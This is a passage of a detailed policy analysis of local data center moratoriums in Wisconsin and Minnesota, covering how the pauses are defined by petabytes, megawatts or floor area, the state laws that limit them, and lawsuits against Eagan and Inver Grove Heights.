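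Manitowoc County's *Ordinance Amending Zoning Map* (2026), the packet of measures prepared for that meeting, includes the text of Ordinance 2026/2028-10. The ordinance halts "the receipt of applications and the granting of all permits or approvals" for placing or building data centers. Its stated purpose is to allow time to research their effects and "establish consistent zoning and regulatory standards".

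The halt on receiving applications matters as much as the halt on granting permits, because Wisconsin law requires a local government to judge an application by the rules in force on the day it arrives. If the county had only stopped granting permits, a developer could have applied during the pause and required the county to use the old rules.

### Is one petabyte a sensible limit?

The ordinance originally covered any facility that houses "computing and networking equipment, along with storage and management systems". Supervisor Shae Sortwell, also a Republican state representative, thought this was too broad. "My cell phone is a data processing piece of equipment," he told Seehafer News. His amendment limited the pause to facilities "with the capability of managing more than 1 petabyte of data".

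A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. Fifty 20-terabyte hard drives hold that much, fit in a single cabinet, and together draw about half a kilowatt, less than half of what an average household uses. A hospital or an engineering firm could exceed the limit with equipment that no neighbor would notice.

The limit is therefore very low. It exempts phones, office servers and most small businesses, as Sortwell wanted, and it covers every hyperscale data center. But it also covers many facilities in between that pose none of the problems the towns raised. Storage is also the wrong thing to measure, because residents were worried about water, noise, farmland and electricity, and an AI data center's demand for power comes mainly from its processors.

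The limit would also be difficult to enforce. An owner can double a building's storage by changing the drives, without any construction. The word "managing" is unclear because a small office can manage data stored in another state. NBC 26's *Manitowoc County Board bans AI Data centers for 18 months* (2026) described the limit as applying to data "housed" in the building, a more natural test that the board did not adopt. A limit on electric power, such as Eagan's, would follow the actual burden more closely, and a county could check it against the utility connection.

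The flaw is tolerable in a temporary measure. The worst likely result is that a harmless server room waits 18 months or the county has to interpret its own definition generously. The board would do more damage by keeping the petabyte criterion in its permanent rules.

### When the pause ends

In June 2026, Seehafer News reported that the pause would end "next September". *Manitowoc County Considers More Restrictions on Data Centers* (Zimmermann, 2026) gave the same month. Both reports are wrong if the pause runs its full term.

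The pause lasts eighteen months from the date the county published the ordinance. Publication could not have come before the vote on April 28, 2026, so the pause will expire on October 28, 2027, at the earliest, unless the county first adopts new data center rules or rescinds the pause.

### The law on "development moratoriums"

Wisconsin's restrictions are in two statutes that are easy to confuse. *2011 Wisconsin Act 144* created section 66.1002, which defines a "development moratorium" as a moratorium on rezoning or on approving the division of land, and lets cities, villages and towns adopt one under strict conditions. Section 59.69(4) bans counties from imposing development moratoriums, under a provision the Legislature added in its 2015–16 session. The sentence containing the ban leaves counties free to impose "a moratorium that is not a development moratorium".

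| | City, village or town | County |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on rezoning or land division | Allowed, with conditions | Forbidden |
| Evidence required | Written report from an engineer or, for health and safety threats, a public health professional | Not applicable |
| Notice before the hearing | At least 30 days | Not applicable |
| Maximum length | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 6 | Not applicable |
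| Other kinds of pause | Section 66.1002 does not cover them | Existing powers preserved |

The conditions in the table come from the Wisconsin Legislature's current text of section 66.1002. A municipality must also explain how it chose the length of the pause and exempt any request that would have little or no effect on the problem. Anhalt had the time limits in mind when he proposed a year plus six months. Those limits don't bind counties, so the Manitowoc board set an 18-month pause from the start without having to justify an extension.

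The county relied on the gap the legislature had left. Its ordinance halts permits for one kind of building and ends with a declaration that it "is not intended to be, and does not, constitute a 'development moratorium'". Richard Loeza, an analyst at the state's Legislative Reference Bureau, pointed to that language in WTAQ's *Why Wisconsin state law can complicate data center moratoriums for county governments* (2026) and called the ordinance "just a different kind of moratorium".

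No court has ruled on whether state law forbids the county's pause. A judge would probably look at what the pause stops, because a county can't change what a measure does by calling it something else. The phrase "all permits or approvals" weakens the county's case. A data center on farmland would need a rezoning, and if that counts as one of the approvals, the county has paused some rezonings, which is close to what the legislature forbade.

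The county can reasonably answer that the statute is about moratoriums on rezoning, and Manitowoc County hasn't stopped rezoning land. On the night the board adopted the pause, it also approved all six ordinary rezonings that the commission had sent it. Sortwell offered a weaker argument, that the county's lawyer expected the pause to survive because it is temporary. Every development moratorium is temporary, so that can't distinguish a lawful pause from an unlawful one.

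The county could also read its ordinance narrowly, as a halt on zoning permits that leaves developers free to request a rezoning. It would lose little by doing so, because the board can reject a rezoning on its merits and the town can veto it. A county that copies the ordinance could remove most of the doubt by stating that developers can still request rezonings and land divisions.

### Dane County copies the wording

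Patrick Miles, who chairs the Dane County Board, wanted a pause in fall 2025, when the developer QTS proposed a data center in the town of Vienna that involved annexing land to the village of DeForest. He dropped the idea after the county's lawyers told him that state law explicitly prohibited it. In May 2026, members of Dane County's data center committee learned about Manitowoc County's ordinance. Miles asked the lawyers to reconsider in light of it, and they concluded that its wording avoided the ban.

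Miles introduced a similar measure on May 22, and the board approved it on June 4. Dane County improved on the model it followed by limiting the pause to hyperscale data centers, which avoids the problem with petabytes. The committee expects to finish in May 2027, leaving the board about six months to write rules before the pause ends in December.

Dane County may have taken a greater legal risk than Manitowoc County in one respect, because it adopted its pause by resolution. Manitowoc County amended its zoning code by ordinance, which is the method Ohm recommends. He bases this advice partly on a 1995 case, *Lake Bluff Housing Partners v. City of South Milwaukee*, in which a city had paused building permits for a single property by resolution. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that pause for the purposes of the case but questioned whether it was legal.

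The wording spread beyond counties to a draft in the Village of Ashwaubenon's *Ordinance O6-1-26* (2026), which contains the same declaration that the measure is not a development moratorium. A village may adopt a development moratorium, so it doesn't need the declaration to get around a ban. But if the declaration is valid, the village can skip the engineer's report and the other conditions in section 66.1002.

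### Brown County and Cassville

Brown County, which includes Green Bay and Greenleaf, did not adopt a pause, although some residents wanted one. County officials told WTAQ that the county couldn't impose a pause because of how zoning works there, and that even if it could, the state ban would make one unlikely.

Manitowoc County's wording may address the second reason but not the first, because a county can't withhold zoning permits for land where it doesn't issue them. In at least part of Brown County, the towns do the zoning. The Town of New Denmark cited its own zoning authority when it adopted a one-year pause by resolution, noting that it had no rules for data centers. Brown County residents who want a pause therefore have to persuade their town or village board, and its pause can't stop a project across the boundary.

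The village of Wrightstown held listening sessions in May 2026, before any formal proposal, so that its board would know what residents wanted if a developer asked for a rezoning or an annexation. Cloverleaf confirmed to WPR that it had held preliminary talks with the village. The nearby city of Kaukauna had already decided in January to allow data centers in its industrial zones, subject to the city council's approval.

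The town of Cassville, in southwestern Wisconsin, started with less power than any of these. Its residents first gave the town zoning authority, and the town then adopted a two-year halt on data centers in April 2026. Two years is longer than section 66.1002 allows, but it is the maximum under an older statute on interim zoning. Ohm describes that statute as available only to places that can zone but haven't yet adopted a zoning ordinance. Cassville had just gained the power to zone, so it may have qualified.

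The county already zones Mishicot's land, so the town could not simply have copied Cassville's approach. Petitioning the county was quicker than trying to leave county zoning, and it produced one set of rules for neighboring towns that a single 6,000-acre project could have spanned.

### The draft permanent rules

By early June 2026, six weeks after the vote, county officials had nearly finished drafting the permanent ordinance. Martell, by then the county executive, said the planning commission and the county's lawyer were preparing it. He promised several public hearings and said residents would see the draft well before any vote. Zimmermann reported that the ordinance would regulate where data centers could go and how developers would get approval.

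The most recent reports on the draft date from that month, and none records a vote. The board has until at least late October 2027, so it is not behind schedule. Anhalt had welcomed the extra six months because he thought the county would need them to investigate and write rules. But the research was supposed to come first, and a draft that was almost complete in June can't reflect much study of local water supplies or of how data centers elsewhere in the state perform. The commission could still use the hearings to add that research.

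The board may also need more than a simple majority. Wisconsin requires two-thirds of a governing body's members to approve a zoning change that reduces the permitted uses of land, unless the landowner requests or agrees to it. If an existing category in the county code could cover a data center, a landowner could argue that new restrictions require a two-thirds vote.

Aaron Bilyeu, Cloverleaf's chief development officer, told WTAQ (2026) that finished guidelines would be "a positive" because developers would know the rules, and that an outright ban would worry the company more than the pause. Sortwell didn't expect Cloverleaf to force its way into a community that was unwilling to talk. The company was still looking for sites in northeast Wisconsin in May. A developer willing to wait could apply in Manitowoc County as soon as the new rules take effect.

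## Deciding what the pause covers: Eagan, Minnesota

Eagan, a suburb south of St. Paul, based its pause on electric power and distance from homes, whereas Manitowoc County based its pause on how much data a center could manage. Eagan's interim ordinance stops any new data center that would use more than 20 MW or stand within 500 feet of residential land. Developers can still apply to build smaller data centers farther from homes.

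### Why Eagan didn't wait for a proposal

Eagan officials began discussing data centers as residents around the region raised questions about them, according to the Star Tribune. More than ten potential large projects were in development in Minnesota, and residents had fought proposals in Hermantown and Farmington. No developer had officially proposed a new large data center in Eagan.

Acting early makes a pause easier to defend legally, because a developer will find it hard to argue that a council targeted a project that didn't exist yet. But Eagan's council had to guess what kind of data center might come, and it had to choose its limits before the study that could have informed them.

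The council held a public hearing on February 17, 2026, where Mayor Mike Maguire said the "size and scope" of the new generation of data centers were giving the council pause. In *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments*, a report for Minnesota's public radio network, Colvin quotes him as also wanting to know how a larger data center in Minnesota would differ from one in Virginia or Georgia. This is sensible to study because water and electricity figures from Georgia's warmer climate may be a poor guide for Minnesota. Noise and building size probably differ much less.

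Residents at the hearing were worried about energy and water. Leo Caravello told the council that water was one reason data centers were coming to Minnesota, and that the state's supply was abundant but not infinite. Susan Johnson, a longtime Eagan resident, applauded the council for reining in large data centers, and she believed it was the first in the state to do so. The council then approved the ordinance unanimously.

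### In what sense Eagan was first

The City of Eagan calls its ordinance "a first of its kind in Minnesota". Before the vote, the Star Tribune reported more narrowly that Eagan could be the first Minnesota city to pause data centers or cryptocurrency mining "based on size or proximity to residential areas". MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026) called Eagan the first city in the state to put a hard pause on data centers of any kind.

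The broader claim is probably also true, since *Minnesota Moratoria* lists no earlier pause. But neighboring Bloomington had already regulated data centers in its *Ordinance No. 2022-43* (2022), which defined them, required a conditional use permit and set performance standards. Bloomington wrote these permanent rules without the pressure of the AI building boom, and Eagan's staff could use them as a starting point.

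### The data centers Eagan already had

The council had approved four data centers before the pause. The city's announcement gives these details.

| Data center | Type | Floor area | Power | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former Unisys site | Enterprise | Not given | Not given | New owner planned to keep it running |
| DataBank | Colocation | 90,000 sq ft | Not given | Open since 2015 |
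| Centra, at a former Thomson Reuters site | Colocation | 100,000 sq ft | 12 MW | Due to open in late summer |
| Oppidan | Edge | 61,554 sq ft | 5 MW | Under construction, due to open in fall |

An enterprise data center serves the company that owns it. An edge data center is a small one placed close to its users so that data travels less far. Colvin counted only two data centers in Eagan, presumably because the other two had not opened.

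The Star Tribune described all four as small compared with recent proposals elsewhere. The 20 MW limit therefore still allows more data centers like the ones Eagan already has. During the pause, a developer could build one two-thirds more powerful than Centra's if the site were far enough from homes.

### What the ordinance says

The ordinance adds a section titled "Interim Use: Data Center Regulations Study" to the city code. No new data center may use more than 20 MW of power. "Use" could mean the most a data center can draw or what it actually draws. The difference is large because operators often fill a building over several years. A data center with a 40 MW connection might draw 10 MW in its first year. The city would do better to count the capacity of the connection, since it can't easily make an operator remove computers later.

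The distance limit is 500 feet. The city's announcement measures it from "residential homes", while FOX 9's *Minnesota's first-ever ban on data center, crypto operations approved* measures it from areas zoned for homes. *Minnesota Moratoria*, which is based on a draft of the ordinance, has the fullest wording and measures it from property that is residentially "zoned or guided". Guided land is land that a city's long-term plan sets aside for a particular use, so this wording includes empty fields planned for houses.

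A circle with a 500-foot radius covers 18 acres, so the distance rules out a lot of land in a suburb. It gives only modest protection against noise, though. Sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so equipment that produced 80 decibels at 50 feet would still produce about 60 at 500 feet, roughly the level of a conversation. Walls and trees would reduce that, but noise from a long bank of fans would fade more slowly. The distance is a reasonable way to decide which projects should wait, but it wouldn't replace a noise limit in the permanent rules.

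Both limits also apply to cryptocurrency mining, in which operators run computers around the clock to process transactions and earn digital coins. Like a data center, a mine needs power and cooling. If the ordinance had left mining out, an operator could have tried to avoid the pause by describing a new facility as a mine.

FOX 9 reported that the city will issue no building permits to construct, alter or expand a structure during the pause, except for necessary repairs. An operator could presumably replace a broken chiller but not add one to cool more computers.

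*Minnesota Moratoria* also reports that the owner of an existing or approved data center may improve it only if the work doesn't allow the facility to use more than 9 MW. Neither the city's announcement nor FOX 9's report on the adopted ordinance mentions this cap, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. The cap would have strange effects if it exists. Centra's 12 MW facility would exceed it on the day it opened, and a new developer could build a 19 MW data center on a site away from homes while the owner of an existing one next door couldn't expand from 8 MW to 10 MW.

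The pause ends on February 17, 2027, unless the council lifts it earlier. Meanwhile, city staff are to study data centers' energy and water use, noise, and long-term effects on infrastructure, as well as changing design standards and how future data centers would fit into Eagan's zoning. Staff and any consultants will then recommend "reasonable restrictions" to the council.

### Either limit or both?

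News reports disagree about whether the pause applies to projects that break either limit or only to those that break both. Colvin wrote, and MPR News repeated in July, that the pause focused on projects that would use more than 20 MW within 500 feet of homes, which implies that a project must break both. The city and FOX 9 say that breaking either one is enough.

The city's version is the one to rely on. The draft, as *Minnesota Moratoria* summarizes it, also joins the limits with "or". Only that reading suits the council's purpose, because if both limits had to apply, a developer could have put a 200 MW campus 600 feet from the nearest house.

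Four invented proposals show how much depends on the word "or".

| Proposal | Power | Distance from residential land | Either limit is enough (the city's version) | Both limits must apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small data center in a business park | 5 MW | 2,000 ft | Not paused | Not paused |
| Small data center beside townhouses | 5 MW | 300 ft | Paused | Not paused |
| Large data center on industrial land | 60 MW | 2,000 ft | Paused | Not paused |
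| Expansion of an existing data center | From 8 to 12 MW | 300 ft | Paused | Not paused |

If both limits had to apply, the pause would stop none of the four. The expansion is the least certain case because the answer may depend on the 9 MW cap. The cap makes no difference here because the site is within 500 feet of residential land, the owner wants more than a repair, and 12 MW is over the cap anyway. If the owner wanted to expand only from 8 MW to 8.5 MW, the pause would still stop the work under FOX 9's account of the ordinance, but the reported cap would seem to allow it.

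The business park proposal still needs the city's ordinary approvals, which it would go through under the old rules. So would a 19 MW project on the same site, although 19 MW equals the average draw of about 15,800 households. A developer might also try to file two adjacent 19 MW buildings as separate projects. A city that copies Eagan's limit should state that the limit applies to the combined power of everything on a site, including later phases.

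### Megawatts or square feet?

Other councils have used floor area instead. On September 1, 2026, Mattoon, in central Illinois, adopted a pause for new data centers larger than 21,780 square feet (half an acre). The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) says that the pause also covers land up to 1.5 miles outside the city, where Mattoon controls zoning, and that existing businesses can carry on as before. The Minneapolis council used a threshold of 350,000 square feet, but only to decide which downtown projects to exempt.

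Floor area is a poor guide to how much power a data center needs. Oppidan's building in Eagan will draw about 81 watts per square foot and Centra's 120, while Bommarito gives 200 to 400 for hyperscale buildings. The next table uses those figures to convert each city's limit from floor area to power, or from power to floor area.

| Limit | At the density of Eagan's data centers | At hyperscale density |
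|---|---|---|
| Eagan: 20 MW | 167,000–246,000 sq ft | 50,000–100,000 sq ft |
| Minneapolis: 350,000 sq ft | 28–42 MW | 70–140 MW |
| Mattoon: 21,780 sq ft | 1.8–2.6 MW | 4.4–8.7 MW |

A building of 350,000 square feet could therefore draw anything from 28 to 140 MW. Developers are also fitting more computing into each square foot, so a limit on floor area becomes looser over time. This hardly matters for Mattoon's limit, which is low enough to cover any hyperscale building, along with many small projects that a council might have no reason to fear. In Inver Grove Heights, Eagan's neighbor, a developer proposed a data center of about 55,000 square feet and 5 MW, according to FOX 9's *Inver Grove Heights City Council votes to pass data center moratorium*. That is two and a half times Mattoon's limit and a quarter of Eagan's.

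Floor area still has practical advantages. Every developer submits it on a site plan, city planners check it routinely, and an owner can't change it by installing new equipment. Zoning can clearly limit a building's size, but a limit on megawatts is easier to challenge. Eagan Capital, a data center owner that has sued the city, argues that only state regulators may control electricity demand.

Megawatts are still the better measure for a pause, if the city has the authority to use them. A data center's power determines how much heat the operator has to remove, and removing it causes most of the noise and much of the water use that residents worry about. Floor area is more useful where residents object to the building itself, or where a city wants to fill empty space. A council can also use both measures. A draft ordinance from Savannah, Georgia, would pause data centers of 10 MW or more and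 also stop owners from converting warehouses and large industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet into data centers.

Whichever unit it picks, a council should exempt computers that only support another business on the same property. When planning commissioners in Hastings, Minnesota, recommended a one-year pause in July 2026, they wanted it to cover sites where the data center is the main use and to spare an existing business that needs its own servers (City of Hastings, 2026). This approach would exempt a hospital's server room more reliably than Manitowoc County's one-petabyte limit does.

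Eagan's pause is also better designed than Mattoon's because it has a fixed end date. Mattoon's renews every year until the council changes or ends it, so it becomes a ban in practice if the council does nothing.

### How Minneapolis ran out of time

Two Minneapolis council members, Aurin Chowdhury and Jason Chavez, gave notice in April 2026 that they would propose a pause. The original proposal was for one year, but on May 21 the council voted 8–5 to introduce a six-month version.

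The pause took effect as soon as the council introduced it, more than a month before the final vote. MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the final vote, on June 25, was 7–5. Other cities could also start a pause on introduction if their law allows it. Lake County's deferral of applications in Illinois serves the same purpose.

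The Minneapolis pause stopped owners from opening, reopening or expanding a data center of any size, unless the project was downtown and smaller than 350,000 square feet, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis data center pause heads back to City Council* (2026). That is much broader than the description in Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026), which said the pause applied to data centers larger than 350,000 square feet.

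Supporters of the exemption hoped data centers would fill empty office buildings and slow the fall in downtown property values. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer later argued that when those values collapse, the tax bill "moves onto homeowners and renters". Local unions, which wanted the construction work, largely opposed the pause itself. A representative of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said the dangers of poorly regulated data centers included water use, electricity bills, noise and air pollution.

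The exemption suited a city that wanted to reuse old buildings, but its limit of 350,000 square feet was generous. Few old office towers could probably supply the power and cooling a hyperscale data center needs, though a limit in megawatts would have removed the doubt. A downtown site could also draw opposition. A developer dropped a plan to buy the Star Tribune's former printing plant, next to apartment buildings in the North Loop, after a public backlash.

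City staff spent the pause drafting permanent rules. The version that reached the council in November would have allowed new data centers only in existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts. On November 12, the council added a requirement that it approve each new data center, then passed the ordinance 7–6. According to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026), Chowdhury wanted the council to be able to consider each data center's purpose, such as AI surveillance.

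Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. He said he would have signed the staff's version, which he called one of the strictest in the country. He objected to a council vote on every project, which he said would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and amount to a ban in practice. On November 20, the council fell short of the nine votes it needed to override him. The pause expired the next day with no new rules in place (MPR News, *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month*, 2026).

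Frey had a point about predictability, since a developer can design a building to meet a noise limit but not to win seven votes. Liberty Township, in Ohio, accepted that drawback when it required its trustees to vote on each project, but its trustees were unanimous and had no mayor to persuade. Members of the Minneapolis council knew Frey opposed the requirement before they added it, and left themselves nine days to deal with a veto. Under the original one-year proposal, they would have had until spring 2027.

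The council sent a replacement ordinance to the planning commission the day the override failed. CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance, city council takes step* links to a video that describes a new deal, which would limit data centers to downtown, cap their size and not require a council vote on each project. The commission will hold a hearing on December 14, and the council expects to vote on December 17. Until the new rules take effect, Minneapolis has to rely on zoning categories that Chowdhury said the city designed for older telecommunications equipment.

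### Where else in Minnesota

At least four other local governments in the state adopted pauses within about five months of Eagan's.

- Carver, on April 6, for one year. The city had no active proposal but thought that land it might annex could attract one.
- Inver Grove Heights, on May 11, for one year, with the 5 MW project already under review. Hoodline's *Inver Grove Heights Slams Brakes on Data Center Plan After Nail-Biter Vote* (2026) reported that the pause specifically included that site.
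- Elko New Market, on May 14, until May 13, 2027.
- Wright County, by the time of FOX 9's *Eagan data center moratorium*, a summer report on the lawsuit.

Unlike Eagan's pause, Elko New Market's has no minimum size. The City of Elko New Market's *Summary of Interim Ordinance No. 345* (2026) describes a halt on locating, establishing or operating data centers in the city. A rule like that is quicker to write and doesn't exempt a 19 MW project, but it stops small data centers that may cause no trouble.

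Other places, including Hastings and Rochester, were considering pauses later in the year. Rochester's city council scheduled a vote for November, according to Sasquatch 107.7's *Rochester City Council to Vote on Temporary Data Center Development Moratorium*.

Leigh Currie of the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, which has sued over other data centers, told FOX 9 that local pauses are spreading because Minnesota has no statewide permit or review that a data center must pass before construction, leaving cities to "take matters into their own hands". In February, FOX 9 had reported the reverse concern, that a patchwork of local pauses would make statewide standards harder to write.

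### How far Eagan's study has got

As of early December 2026, Eagan does not appear to have published any findings from its study, though staff may well have done work that isn't public. About ten weeks of the pause remain, and the city still has to finish the study, make recommendations and put an ordinance to a vote by February 17. Slow progress could also hurt the city in court, because *Almquist* requires a city to carry out its study promptly.

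State law will limit the rules Eagan can adopt after the study. According to the City of Minneapolis' *Data centers*, the state building code governs a building's components and systems, and Minnesota cities can't add their own requirements. Eagan could therefore probably set a noise limit at the property line but not tell an operator which chiller to install. Under the same restriction, Minneapolis planned to limit the size and location of data centers, reduce their noise and make developers report their expected energy and water use. Eagan's staff could borrow much of that draft, along with Bloomington's standards, if they are short of time.

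## Handling projects already under way: the Minnesota lawsuits

The owner of an existing data center sued Eagan in June 2026, four months after the city's pause took effect. Eagan promised to fight the lawsuit. In July, a developer sued neighboring Inver Grove Heights, which had paused a project already under review. The city exempted the project in September.

### What an interim ordinance can do

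Minnesota cities can pause development under section 462.355, subdivision 4, of the state's planning law, published in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Planning, Zoning*. A city can adopt an interim ordinance if it is conducting or has authorized a study of changes to its comprehensive plan or development rules, or has held or scheduled a hearing on such changes. It can also adopt one after annexing land for which it has no rules. The ordinance's purpose must be to protect the planning process and the health, safety and welfare of residents. The council can then "regulate, restrict, or prohibit any use" in all or part of the city for up to one year.

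A Minnesota city therefore doesn't have to prove that data centers are dangerous before it pauses them. California requires more for an emergency pause. In September 2026, a judge there found that Imperial County had too little evidence of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

Minnesota law requires a public hearing before an interim ordinance only if the ordinance restricts livestock farming or housing, so a council could pause data centers at a single meeting unless the city's own rules require more. Hastings planned two readings, with a public hearing at the second (Hinzman, 2026, *1st Reading\Schedule Public Hearing*). Inver Grove Heights used three readings, with 46 days between the first and last votes. A slower process gives residents time to comment, but it also gives developers time to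 file applications or prepare a lawsuit.

Extending a pause is much harder than adopting one. The council must hold a hearing 15 to 30 days before the ordinance expires, then adopt written findings that the extension meets one of the grounds in the law. A city can continue its pause for up to 120 days after a government agency completes a legally required review, or after the end of another process that a law or court order requires. A city that had no comprehensive plan when it adopted the pause can add up to a year.

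An unfinished study isn't on that list. If Eagan wants to extend its pause beyond February 17, 2027, it will have to hold the hearing between January 18 and February 2 and have a reason other than needing more time. It might have one if its new rules required a change to its comprehensive plan, because the Metropolitan Council, the regional planning agency for the Twin Cities, reviews such changes.

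### When one company's plans prompt the pause

*Almquist*, the 1976 case that required good faith and a prompt study, also required that a pause not discriminate. This last requirement matters most when a council acts because of one unpopular project.

In *Medical Services v. City of Savage* (1992), Minnesota's court of appeals rejected a pause Savage had used to delay one company's plant for processing infectious waste. But in *Pawn America v. City of St. Louis Park* (2010), the state's supreme court upheld a pause the city adopted after a company sought to open a pawnshop. St. Louis Park had authorized a study of its rules, and the court accepted that the pause protected the study.

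One application can therefore prompt a lawful pause, but the city must really intend to study the whole category of development. A judge can look for that intention in the ordinance's wording, the meeting minutes, and the work staff did afterward.

### What a pending application protects

Filing an application protects a developer less in Minnesota than in Wisconsin, where officials decide an application under the rules in force on the day it was filed. In Minnesota, a developer generally gains a vested right to finish a project under the old rules only after making enough progress on the project itself.

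Section 15.99 of Minnesota law gives a city 60 days to decide a zoning request, and the city can take up to 60 more if it notifies the applicant in writing. If the city doesn't deny the request in time, the law treats it as approved. An interim ordinance can't extend this deadline for an application filed before the ordinance took effect. A council that adopts a pause and sets a pending application aside could therefore approve the project by accident.

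| Stage of the project when the pause begins | What Minnesota law protects |
|---|---|
| No application | Nothing specific to the project |
| Application filed | The deadline for a decision |
| Subdivision with preliminary approval | The subdivision, which a pause can't halt or delay |
| Construction well advanced | Usually the right to finish |
| Data center operating lawfully | The right to continue, repair and replace, but not to expand |

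The right to keep operating ends if the owner stops the use for more than a year. The owner also still needs ordinary permits, which became an issue in Eagan.

### Eagan Capital's lawsuit

Eagan Capital's dispute with the city concerns the former Unisys site. The City of Eagan's *Eagan Establishes Data Center Moratorium* gives the site's address as 3199 Pilot Knob Road. City staff found that someone had installed temporary chillers on trailers there and started using them without the required permits.

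Eagan Capital asked for an interim use permit, which allows a temporary use of land until a set date or event and is unrelated to an interim ordinance. The council denied the permit in May 2026 "because the proposed use was not lawful under the property's current zoning", the city told MPR News.

The company filed its complaint on June 15. It alleged that Eagan had no authority to impose a temporary suspension, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the interim ordinance law. It also argued, more narrowly, that the state's Public Utilities Commission has "exclusive authority to regulate electricity demand in Minnesota". According to FOX 9, Eagan Capital pointed out that the pause exempts data centers that use less electricity.

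The commission sets rates and terms of service for eight major electric and gas utilities. Eagan's 20 MW limit determines only which data centers can locate in the city during the pause, not what a utility charges or how it serves customers. The interim ordinance law lets a council restrict "any use", and Eagan can argue that a large data center is a different use of land from a small one. Eagan Capital's argument would have the strange result that a city could halt every data center for a year but couldn't exempt the ones that draw the least power.

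The argument could cause more trouble for permanent rules. The state's list of what zoning can regulate includes the location, height, bulk and size of buildings and the use of land, but not electricity. Eagan could reduce the risk by basing its permanent limits on noise, floor area and distance from homes, even though power is a better guide to a data center's effects.

Eagan Capital would also have to show that the pause caused its losses. The city of Eagan says it denied the permit because of the site's existing zoning. If that is right, the company could get the pause overturned and still not get its permit. The city said it was confident in its position and would "vigorously defend its moratorium".

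### Is Eagan Capital asking for only $50,000?

News reports said Eagan Capital wanted $50,000 in damages. That would be a tiny sum for a data center owner, and it is very unlikely to be an estimate of the company's losses.

Under rule 8.01 of Minnesota's Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff who seeks more than $50,000 in damages that have no fixed amount yet states only that it wants more than $50,000. The reported figure almost certainly comes from this standard wording. The company's eventual claim could be much larger, so the figure is a poor guide to how much money is at stake for Eagan.

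### The city's case over the chillers

On November 2, Eagan announced its own legal action over the chillers, separate from Eagan Capital's lawsuit. Minnesota cities can ask a court to enforce their zoning rules whether or not they have a pause, so a judge could strike down the pause and still order Eagan Capital to remove equipment it had no permit to use.

Eagan Capital's best defense may depend on what the chiller trailers were for. State law lets owners of a lawful existing use replace equipment but doesn't give them a right to expand. The company could argue that it was keeping an existing data center running if the trailers only replaced broken chillers, but the city could call them an expansion if they cooled additional computers. Either way, the company would have to explain why it started using them without permits.

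The court set a hearing in Eagan Capital's lawsuit for August 12. As of early December, neither case appears to have a published ruling on the merits. The pause could expire before a judge decides whether it was valid, which would leave the parties to argue mainly about damages and the chillers.

### The project in Inver Grove Heights

Inver Grove Heights was in a weaker position because a developer had already applied to build there. The proposed building was about 55,000 square feet, on a 13.9-acre industrial site on Carmen Avenue next to South St. Paul's airport. It would start at 3 MW and later expand to 5 MW.

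The developer said it would pay for the new power infrastructure. It planned a closed-loop cooling system that would need about 70,000 gallons of water to fill. Generators would stand behind a 23-foot wall, and the developer promised to keep noise at the property line to a maximum of 45 decibels, below the city's nighttime limit of 50. Residents worried about noise, water, electricity and home values.

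The city's existing rules gave it little reason to refuse. West St. Paul Reader's *Proposed Data Center for Inver Grove Heights* reported that several planning commissioners opposed the project but had no legal basis for denying it. According to Hoodline, Jason Ziemer, the city's community development director, had said that if the developer met the minimum standards, "they have a right to proceed". That statement would have been useful to the developer in court.

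### Sorting out the votes and the names

The city's pause took several votes, and news outlets sometimes reported an early one as final.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Planning commission reviewed the project | Approved, 6–3 |
| April 27 | Council considered the site plan | Postponed unanimously |
| May 11 | Council's first vote on the pause | Passed, 3–2 |
| Late May | Second reading of the pause | Decision delayed until June |
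| June 26 | Third reading of the pause | Adopted, 3–2 |
| September 14 | Exemption for the project | Approved, 3–1 |

Sources differ on whether Inver Grove Heights adopted its one-year data center moratorium on May 11, the date many accounts give. CBS News' *Inver Grove Heights officials approve 1-year moratorium on data centers* described that day's vote as approval, and NoticeRegistry's *Ordinance*, an AI-assisted summary of the legal notice, lists May 11 as the adoption date. But FOX 9's *Inver Grove Heights threatened with legal action over planned data center* described the late May meeting as the second reading. The council then postponed its decision after the developer threatened to sue.

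June 26 is therefore the better date for the start of the pause. MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights approves one-year moratorium on data centers* reported that the city approved the pause that day. Mayor Brenda Dietrich and council member John Murphy voted against it. A June start also fits later reports that other developers would have to wait until at least June 2027.

Reports differ on who the developer was, but the company that threatened the city and later sued it was QLevr, which is based in Florida. CBS News called Fortress Investment Group, a California investment firm, the developer. Hoodline, citing the newspaper Finance & Commerce, named T5 Data Centers of Atlanta as the applicant. Fortress may have been an investor and T5 a construction or operating partner, but the reports don't establish what either company did.

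### QLevr's case against the pause

QLevr said that state law protected its application because it had filed before the council voted, according to FOX 9's *Data center ban proposal paused by Inver Grove Heights City Council*. The law did protect the deadline for a decision, but *Pawn America* shows that a city may change its rules while a company is seeking approval.

QLevr had a better argument when it sued in Dakota County District Court in July. It said it had followed the zoning rules and the city had then adopted a pause "specifically designed to stop that project". The timing helped QLevr, because the council proposed the pause while reviewing the company's site plan. Naming the site in the ordinance did little for the city, since a citywide pause would have covered it anyway, and it made the case look more like *Medical Services*.

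The city could argue that its pause covered every new data center and that it had ordered a study of noise, water, sewers and zoning. A similar defense succeeded in *Pawn America*, so council member Mary T'Kach had reason to believe the city might win. But QLevr also had a plausible case, and the city had a lot to lose.

### From $150 million to $20 million

QLevr had threatened to sue as early as April 16. Its lawyers later put its possible damages at more than $150 million. Jason Kuboushek, a lawyer for the city, told the council before the June vote that the figure was only the company's allegation, though he expected a damage award if QLevr won.

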